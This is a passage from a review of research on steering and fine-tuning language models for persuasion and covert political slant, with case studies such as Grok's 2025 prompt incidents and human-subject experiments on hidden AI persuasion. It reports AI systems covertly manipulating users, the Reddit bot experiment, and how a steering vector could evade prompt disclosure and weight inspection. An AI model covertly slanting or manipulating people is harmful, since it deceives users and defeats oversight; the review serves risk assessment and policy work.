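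Most replacements had almost no effect. A few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect, and in Llama 3 the most important was head 24 of layer 17. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Restoring only a head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. A single direction largely determines which option the heads attend to, and heads in earlier layers change the value along this direction when they pick up keywords from the persuasive passage. Shifting an option's representation along this direction made the model choose that option more often, while shifts along random directions had negligible effects. The findings held in four families of open models.

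Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to these heads. It raised accuracy on questions with a misleading passage by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points, so the same correction can be used to make a model harder or easier to fool.

This matters for an assistant that reads untrusted web pages. It has little bearing on covert influence over users, because the mechanism selects an answer from A to D after the model has read an argument. Sun and colleagues did not study how models write arguments or establish whether the mechanism works the same way in free text. Readers who see a report that researchers have found "the persuasion feature" should check whether it involves a model persuading others or being persuaded.

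### Steering towards unprompted attempts

The work most similar to the political experiments is by Chang and colleagues, who wanted to know when a model would start arguing for something without being told to. They took an existing benchmark of 600 claims and removed the instruction to persuade. In each test, a simulated user says that they doubt a claim, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replies, and a second model judges whether the reply tries to persuade the user of the claim.

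Without steering, Qwen did this for 91% of harmless factual claims, 59% of harmless opinions, and 23% of conspiracy theories. It never did it for plainly harmful claims, such as one recommending kidnapping.

The researchers built a persuasion vector from 36 pairs of benchmark examples, each with one persuasion attempt and one non-attempt. They steered with it at single layers (15, 20 or 25) and then at all layers at once. They also tried vectors for three personas: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. None of the four vectors reliably raised the rate of persuasion attempts. The rate rose slightly for some kinds of claim, fell slightly for most, and stayed at zero for plainly harmful claims.

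This null result is more convincing because the persuasion vector was tested on the same benchmark it came from, which should have helped it. The steering method was also working, since the persona vectors did change the character of the answers.

But the experiment could have missed a real effect. It used only 36 pairs, while Gurgurov and colleagues used 2,560 texts for their political vectors. Chang and colleagues report one strength for single layers and one for all layers, while Kim and colleagues tried seven strengths. Chang and colleagues also don't describe a separate check that the persuasion vector changed the text at all.

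Another problem is that the scoring counts only arguments *for* the claim. Suppose the vector made Qwen argue harder for whichever side it already takes. Out of 100 conspiracy theories, it would still support 23 and would debunk the other 77 more forcefully, so its score would stay at 23%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and defend it for harmful topics, where debunking is not dangerous, but the omission weakens the experiment as a test of whether a general persuasion control exists.

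### What fine-tuning did instead

The same team got large changes by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on new examples. For one version of Qwen, they used about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics from a dataset published by Anthropic, after removing those written to deceive. For another, they used replies written in an evil persona. The table shows how often each version argued for three kinds of claim:

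| Kind of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion examples | After evil persona examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The evil version's rate of persuasion attempts on harmless factual claims fell from 91% to 6%, so training mainly changed which side it took rather than making it more persuasive on every kind of claim.

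The result for harmless examples is more surprising and more relevant to companies, which might train a sales assistant this way. If the 600 claims are spread roughly evenly over the benchmark's six categories, each category has about 100 claims. The rise from 23% to 59% is then too large to be chance, but the rise from 0% to 4% is about four claims and could be chance.

Part of the increase may come from the format of the training data. In each example, the user's message was a claim and the reply was an argument for it. The model may have learned to argue for whatever claim comes up, even when the user mentions it only to reject it. That would still be a safety problem, but a narrower one than a general tendency to persuade. Training on arguments for and against each claim would help separate the two explanations.

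All these figures come from one small model, one training run per dataset and an automated judge. Chang and colleagues also built the persuasion vector from 36 pairs but fine-tuned the model on different material, about 1,000 arguments, so the comparison does not show that steering is weaker than fine-tuning when both use the same data.

### Attempts and changed minds can come apart

Even if a test found that steering caused no change at all in how often a model tries to persuade people, steering might still make each attempt change more minds. A steered model might also argue constantly without convincing anyone.

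Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how it affected people's beliefs, in experiments with 10,101 people. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. They call this "explicit steering", but it involved only prompts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic when the model was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more beliefs than a set of information cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

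Tactics sometimes mattered. On financial choices, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs in more people than the other version did, and on health it made more people switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model behaves manipulatively does not consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeds. Both versions argued for a side, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model that would otherwise stay neutral starts to argue.

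It is also hard to say where an attempt to persuade begins. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that models use persuasive techniques in everyday conversations without being told to, mostly by supplying information. When told to persuade, they use these techniques more and stop encouraging the user to reflect. If a direction made a model supply more one-sided facts, users and an automated judge could therefore mistake this for extra helpfulness.

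### Steering for warmth and bargaining

A newer steering experiment had more success with social behaviour. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) built difference-of-means vectors for emotional support, self-disclosure, counter-offers and politeness in Llama 3.1 8B. They first found that swapping activations most favoured the desired reply in very early layers, between 2 and 4. Chang and colleagues' single-layer tests started at layer 15. The choice of layer may not explain their null result, because they used a different model and also steered all layers at once, but it is worth testing.

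People rated single replies steered towards empathy 3.53 out of 5 on average, and unsteered ones 2.54. The samples were small, with at most 46 replies per condition. When a simulated buyer haggled over second-hand goods, steering made it less blunt. Its share of indirect requests was 37%, compared with 24% for a model that had only a prompt. The price hardly changed. The buyer's average improvement on the original price went from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of 18 cents on a $150 item.

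Chebrolu and colleagues argue that the effects build up over longer conversations, but their own comparison undercuts this. The share of positive messages rose from 33% to about 78% when both turns were steered, and it rose just as much when neither was, so the vector didn't cause the increase.

The other party in the negotiations was Mistral 7B, and nobody measured whether a person changed their mind. Steering for warmth changed how the model wrote, which could help someone build false rapport, a use that Chebrolu and colleagues warn about. Some of the steered warmth was clumsy. For example, when one speaker mentioned going sledding with roommates, the model replied that they had grown up into an amazing person. The results don't show whether a warmer chatbot would win more people over to a political position.

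### Training for persuasive effect

Researchers have made language models more persuasive by methods other than steering. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply will be, using 56,283 conversations in which people rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a language model. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

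Choosing among candidates added 2.32 percentage points to the average change in opinion across the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models on the most successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Choosing among candidates added about 0.6 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily.

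Much of the gain seems to come from the quantity of information. Choosing replies with the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation for the Llama models and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, while some instructions based on psychological techniques did worse than the simple one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, finding that AI lost its advantage over coached elite debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

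If a direction for persuasiveness exists, steering along it may mainly make the model include more claims. A team could test this by counting the claims in the steered text and comparing the vector's effect with that of a plain instruction to include more facts. If the instruction works as well, the vector adds little beyond being easier to hide.

Fine-tuning worked better in an October 2026 experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse less, and trained it on conspiracy websites to remove its remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on the same Anthropic dataset that Chang and colleagues used. This step raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale, or by 0.30 standard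 deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments made no detectable difference.

That figure may be unreliable. The comparison model had just been trained to imitate conspiracy blogs, which may have made it worse at arguing, so the persuasion examples could have repaired that damage as well as adding skill. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this study, even though a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The study was also not preregistered. Dalmiere and colleagues' results support the broader point that training can change a small open model's persuasive effect, but the two studies differ on which kind of training works.

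### How the evidence compares with politics

Kim and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength moved essays further in the predicted direction, a basic result that is missing for persuasion. Several other teams then moved political answers in other models, though the political evidence still has gaps.

The one vector built from persuasion attempts did not reliably increase such attempts, and the vectors that did change the text were for warmth and bargaining. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Chebrolu and colleagues measured belief, so their work gives no estimate of how many points a persuasion vector would shift it. A team that publishes a persuasion vector today has no good basis for claiming that it controls persuasiveness or that it is harmless.

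The missing experiment is affordable. Researchers would steer a model while it argues for a fixed position and measure how much readers' opinions change. They would compare that change with the changes after unsteered text and after text steered with a random vector of the same length. Researchers would need about 175 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Dalmiere and colleagues reported, and about 700 per group for an effect half that size.

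Covert political influence may not require a persuasion vector, though. Current models already argue well when prompted to, and a political vector can be used to set which side they argue for. An operator who wants more persuasive replies can also train a reward model and use it to pick the best of several, which has worked on an 8-billion-parameter model without changing its activations.

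## Comparing steering with other ways to slant a model in secret

The harm that a published direction could do depends on what it lets a misuser do that existing methods don't. Suppose a hidden instruction moves a chatbot's answers two points to the right on a seven-point scale, and steering with a published vector also moves them two points. The vector then adds no slant, but it may still add secrecy if outsiders would have found the instruction sooner than the vector. An experiment that tests only steering can't show whether it adds slant or secrecy compared with other methods.

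The older methods are hidden system prompts, fine-tuning and the choice of training data. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and users normally don't see it. For someone who wants to tilt a model's political answers, the methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Precision | Damage to text | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
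| Hidden system prompt | Control of the chatbot, even if another company runs the model | A few sentences, plus extra tokens in every request | Good for specific instructions, with side effects on other topics | Usually small | Readable text that users may extract or staff may leak |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the weights | One modest graphics processor for a small model | Separates left from right, but not neighbouring positions | Depends on the examples | Changed weights and training files |
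| Choice of training data | Control of the original training | Huge, unless the developer is training a model anyway | Poor | Probably small | Data records that outsiders rarely see |
| Steering | The weights and the software that runs them | Research to find a vector, then very little | Better for a broad tilt than for a specific claim | Grows with strength | A vector and some code in the serving stack |

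The row on training data is based on reasoning rather than experiment. A developer that already trains its own models could slant its choice of training text with little extra effort, but it would see the effect only after training and could not easily undo it.

Outsiders who see only a model's answers may notice a slant but be unable to tell which method caused it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves this for a simple case. Suppose a model is equally likely to call a regulation a "safeguard" or a "burden", and the provider adjusts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 before the model picks a word. A differently trained model could have produced 0.7 and 0.3 with no adjustment, so outsiders can't tell the two cases apart, however many answers they collect. Finding the cause requires a leak, inside access or an unmodified copy of the model for comparison. The slant is also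 hard to notice in the first place. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that a hidden agenda can work through framing as well as content, so it looks different from one answer to the next.

### Prompting and fine-tuning against steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares the main methods on one scale. Two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, answered ordinary requests while each method pushed one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

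| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but the second-worst for steering. This matters for the political work because Kim and colleagues and Tam both steered with probe directions. Prompting improved with model size, scoring about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means scored 0.24 on both. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continues, someone misusing a large current model has even less reason to prefer steering.

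Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but not closed it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders. When they chose features with labelled data and tuned the strength for each one, steering came close to a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better. They note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable complaint about a scientific benchmark, but someone misusing a model would use whichever method works. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. Its best versions compared well with other strong steering methods, but the paper still says activation steering generally struggles to outperform prompting.

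How well steering works depends heavily on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) scored prompting and steering from 0 to 4 on personality, sentiment and style. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting averaged 3.1 over all goals and difference-of-means steering averaged 1.98. For broad goals, such as sounding independent or enthusiastic, difference of means scored 2.76 and a specially trained vector 2.94, against about 3 for prompting. When the goal was to include a particular word or phrase, difference of means scored only 0.07.

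A general lean to the left or right looks more like a broad goal, so steering may produce it almost as well as prompting does. A prompt would work much better for making a chatbot repeat one party's talking point. However, Xu and colleagues did not test politics, and the political evidence is mixed. In Zhang's experiments, an instruction to answer as a liberal largely overrode steering when the model chose a presidential candidate, but steering overrode an instruction to rewrite statements neutrally.

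Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in a 2025 political study, the reverse of the AxBench result. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained three small models towards five positions in American politics, from progressive left to conservative right. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, instructions alone put the progressive model 2.44 points to the left of the centrist one. Fine-tuning without instructions produced a gap of 7.38 points. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart, and the difference of about one point between the progressive and ordinary left-wing models could be chance.

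Two differences probably explain the reversal. Paschalides and colleagues started from base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. They also had thousands of examples for each position, whereas AxBench used 144 per concept.

The advantage of fine-tuning also shrinks outside questionnaires. The researchers asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress and compared the resulting ideology scores with those of real politicians. By the paper's stated standard, a model matches a position if its score is within one standard deviation of those politicians' average. The fine-tuned models and the models given only instructions each met this standard in 7 of 15 cases. The fine-tuned models did make fewer large errors, with one score more than two standard deviations from the average, compared with three for instructions alone.

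None of these studies ran prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same political questions with the same raters. A team with a new steering direction could do that by collecting a few hundred more answers, and readers would learn more about misuse from the comparison than from another steering curve.

### What steering might add

If steering adds little power, an operator must have other reasons to use it. Steering might let the operator control the amount of slant precisely and set it differently for each user, without leaving any prompt text for others to find.

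Kim and colleagues' steered essays show that an operator can adjust the strength of a slant, within limits. Studies routinely test several strengths. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), for example, steered along a partisan probe direction and five separate features at five settings each. Across 50 behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that the target trait grows with steering strength up to a point and then declines. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models follow requests less well, whichever steering method they used. An operator would therefore have a limited range of usable strengths. The political studies did not test whether readers notice steering at the low end of that range, which is what a covert operator would most want to know.

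Steering adds no text to the prompt, so a user who tricks the model into revealing its instructions will find nothing about the vector. Fine-tuning shares this advantage. Camargo adds that a runtime change without prompt text could still be detected through response times, word probabilities or an inspection of the servers.

Nobody has shown a working product that varies a political setting by user. Camargo describes a system that raises the steering strength for people it judges receptive and lowers it for people likely to resist, but says explicitly that this is a feasible design, not evidence that any provider does it. The design is technically plausible because the strength is a single number that software can change between requests. But a provider can also send different system prompts to different users, so steering adds more convenience than new capability here.

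### Grok, 2025: slant by system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that also answers posts on his social network, X. Its history in 2025 shows how far a provider can slant a model with written instructions.

In February, Grok briefly stopped giving answers that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. He also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it asked Grok to do.

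On 14 May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI traced the posts to another unauthorised prompt change, which told the bot how to respond on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the existing review. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

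The July changes were company policy. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that some media information is biased (Czopek, 2025). Users noticed the difference within days. Fortune (2025) reported an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

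Late on 7 July, another update went live, and Grok started praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot on X after 16 hours and apologised. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed old code that had brought back outdated instructions. Its engineers had traced the problem to particular lines, including one instructing Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and others instructing it to match the tone of the post it was answering. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Publishing the prompts therefore helped outsiders, but they could not rely on the published history to be complete.

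The New York Times later measured the political effect. It put 41 questions from a survey by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok running the prompts xAI had used at different dates. According to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* notes that a version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So a few sentences caused a large but imprecise shift. The newspaper could rerun the old prompts and compare them, which nobody outside the company could do with a secret vector.

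A model can slant its answers without being instructed to. xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned itself with that. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had changed the prompts in response and shared the details on GitHub.

By March 2026, xAI was advertising a political identity. A spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was the only "non-woke" AI in existence (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). A company that advertises a slant may still keep secret how it produces it.

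Outsiders still can't see everything that reaches the model. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name the candidate a voter should choose in nearly 500 American races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Those tokens may have no political content. When the researchers switched off web search for 30 races, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, so its Republican lean seems to have come mainly from its searches and the sources they found. This suggests that someone could also slant a chatbot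 by controlling its search results, without touching its activations.

### Who would gain from a published vector

**A provider** gains the least slanting power, because it can already write prompts, fine-tune and choose training data. If its model is closed, a vector from someone else's model won't work in it. A published method might save its researchers some time, but a large provider could develop one itself. Steering does give a provider a way around prompt transparency, since a company could truthfully publish its entire system prompt and still slant the answers. Anyone who treats a public prompt as proof of neutrality should therefore ask the company to state whether it also changes activations or word probabilities while the model runs.

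Among misusers, a company that adapts an open-weight model would find a ready-made vector most useful, because the vector fits the copy it already has and saves it from searching for one. But fine-tuning doesn't need much hardware either. Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and released the models, data and code. Dalmiere and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a small model more persuasive, which no one has shown for steering. The vector's main advantage is again secrecy. An inspector can compare a fine-tuned model with the public original and see that the weights differ. A company that steers in its serving software can hand over weights that match the original exactly, so a check of the weights alone would miss the slant.

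The Grok incidents show what **an insider**, meaning an employee who acts without permission, can do by editing a prompt. Twice in four months, one person with access to the prompt changed what a widely used chatbot said about politics. Both changes were in plain English, so they were easy to recognise once someone looked. A steering vector is harder to recognise, because a reviewer can't tell by reading it whether it makes a model more polite or more Republican.

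To steer a model in secret, an insider would need serving software that supports steering. Adding that feature is a bigger change than editing a sentence in the prompt, and more likely to catch a colleague's attention. The danger is greater at a company that already steers its model for legitimate reasons, because an insider would only have to swap one file. There are no known cases of this, so the comparison is inference. It does suggest that a review process like the one xAI promised should cover every file that affects the model's answers, not just the prompt.

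### What the law requires now

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

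The ban does not depend on the technical method, so it applies in the same way to a hidden vector and a hidden prompt. Secret political steering could plausibly count as deceptive, but the harm condition is harder to meet. Camargo observes that a small shift in wording may barely affect any one person but add up across millions, and concludes that undisclosed steering does not automatically break the ban. The case would be much stronger against a chatbot that misled voters about how to vote than against one that described taxes a little more favourably to one party.

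The US rules are more directly relevant but narrower in scope. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put this requirement into contracts. As written, it would prohibit undisclosed political steering but might allow an advertised slant.

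The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, which would not reveal a steering vector unless the vendor chose to mention it. It also tells the government to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The procurement rules also don't apply to the chatbots that the public uses. Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech that AI developers would embed their worldview in every answer, and he called on Congress to pass laws protecting free speech (The New Republic, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, December 2026).

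## Estimating how far covert slant moves people's opinions

Slanted text harms politics only to the extent that it changes what people believe, choose or know. Most steering experiments measure the model's output but not these effects on people.

Covert slant can also wrong people whose opinions don't change. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An operator who secretly tilts a summary deceives the person who asked for a neutral one, even if she still votes as she always has. Newspapers have always been slanted too, but readers usually know a newspaper's politics and can allow for them, which they can't do when a slant is undisclosed.

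Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI agents argue with people on Reddit without revealing that a machine was writing. The forum's moderators objected that the experiment was unauthorised, which holds whether or not the agents changed any minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the agents used in the experiment, which was discontinued. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change and leaves out whether people find the practice legitimate. Covert slant therefore isn't excusable just because its estimated effect on opinion is small.

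### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The closest test of covert slant in everyday use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

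Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-way question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times larger in standard deviations but about 21 times larger in percentage points. These ratios differ partly because of rounding, so the size of the gap is less certain than "twenty times weaker" suggests.

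The estimate of this small effect is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of any two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect of hidden argument could then be zero, or as much as three and a half times the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is reasonable for a chatbot that slants its answers only when one economic policy comes up. An operator who slanted every political answer would have many more chances to influence users, though the effect on their opinions about any single issue might be no greater.

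### How far open persuasion can go

The best evidence for an upper limit comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, elite debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

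A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly worn off when the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

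Election experiments show smaller shifts in party choice. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in a sample of 19,145 people.

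### People who don't know the model is biased

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, split almost evenly between the parties, and told them only that they would be using AI language models. Hidden instructions made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo liberal, conservative or neutral.

In the first task, participants rated their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, on a seven-point scale before and after asking the model about them. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who used the neutral model. The liberal model cut Republicans' odds of such a shift by more than half. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model moved opinions no further than the supposedly neutral model, because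 that model also moved both parties to the left.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved a similar amount the other way. These figures compare budgets before and after participants consulted the model, and only four of the eight underlying shifts differed significantly from the neutral group's. The experiment still shows that people can follow a slanted adviser against their own party's usual priorities.

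Experts can be just as open to influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 data analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four choices between reasonable methods. For each choice, the researchers had secretly picked an option at random and instructed the agent to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. While 77% reused the agent's arguments, only 15% gave it credit. Of those who answered the closing survey, 52% felt the final recommendation was more their own judgement than the agent's.

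The effect on that recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts backed expansion, compared with 36% otherwise. With roughly 25 people on each side, that gap could easily be due to chance. The choices were also not political, so the study is better evidence about how people fail to notice influence than about how far a voter would move.

Shoppers show a similar pattern. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored title.

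### People who do know

A label that only identifies the author as an AI does little to reduce a text's persuasive effect. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study of 1,601 Americans in which written arguments moved support for a policy by nearly 10 points. The shift was about the same whether the label named an AI system, it named a human expert, or there was no label.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence more than a plain label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation showing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. Their opinions moved less than the control group's on all 60 British policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A plain label again had only a small effect. The issues were chosen because AI was persuasive on them, so there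 was plenty of influence to reduce. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning beforehand helps.

Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and their opinions shifted as much as those of people who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness gives no protection, because the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias, and some people may have noticed only because the model had pushed them hard. Noticing bias partway through a conversation is also different from learning the operator's aim before it starts.

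A chatbot can be just as persuasive when people are told it has an interest in their choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one of them strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed its interest in the choice.

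The card experiment is relevant to whether hiding a slant is wrong, as well as to how much harm it does. People responded differently once they knew the aim, so an operator who hides it is withholding something that matters to them. Steering makes such a card harder to write because a steered model has no written instructions for the card to reproduce.

### Why the results differ

The difference between 1 and 21 points probably has more to do with how much persuasive content people saw than with the secrecy in the eight-week experiment. In the card experiment, people's opinions moved more when they didn't know the aim. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI made about 37 checkable claims on the chosen issue, while a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may make very few.

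The effect of slant also depends on whether the user wants the answer. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, about four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, and in the budget task nearly half asked for the model's opinion. Someone looking for advice gives a slanted model a chance to influence them that someone asking for a recipe doesn't.

Opinions on familiar topics are harder to shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports experiments in which AI shifted opinions by about 4 points on a presidential race but by nearly 15 among sceptics of a less partisan ballot measure. Existing supporters may have little room to become more supportive. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* finds that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had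 no detectable effect.

The strength of the slant also varies. Fisher and colleagues told their model which side to take on each topic. Ordinary chatbots slant their answers much less, judging by an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the 2026 midterms. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that personalisation added about 0.1 points of slant on a seven-point scale, mostly through what the answers emphasised. Nobody had set out to slant those answers, so the figure is a guide to accidental slant and doesn't show how much an operator could add deliberately.

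### A worked estimate

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. A rough total therefore needs four numbers:

people moved = audience × share reached × effect × share of the effect that persists

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users and a policy question has two options. The covert effect of 1 point is an average that includes people who never raised the topic, so it applies to all users. The open effect of 21 points applies only to people who have the conversation. CITP Blog gives 8% as the lowest survey estimate of American adults who have used AI for election information. Unsolicited messages draw a much smaller share of people into conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm's 3 million texts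 led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%.

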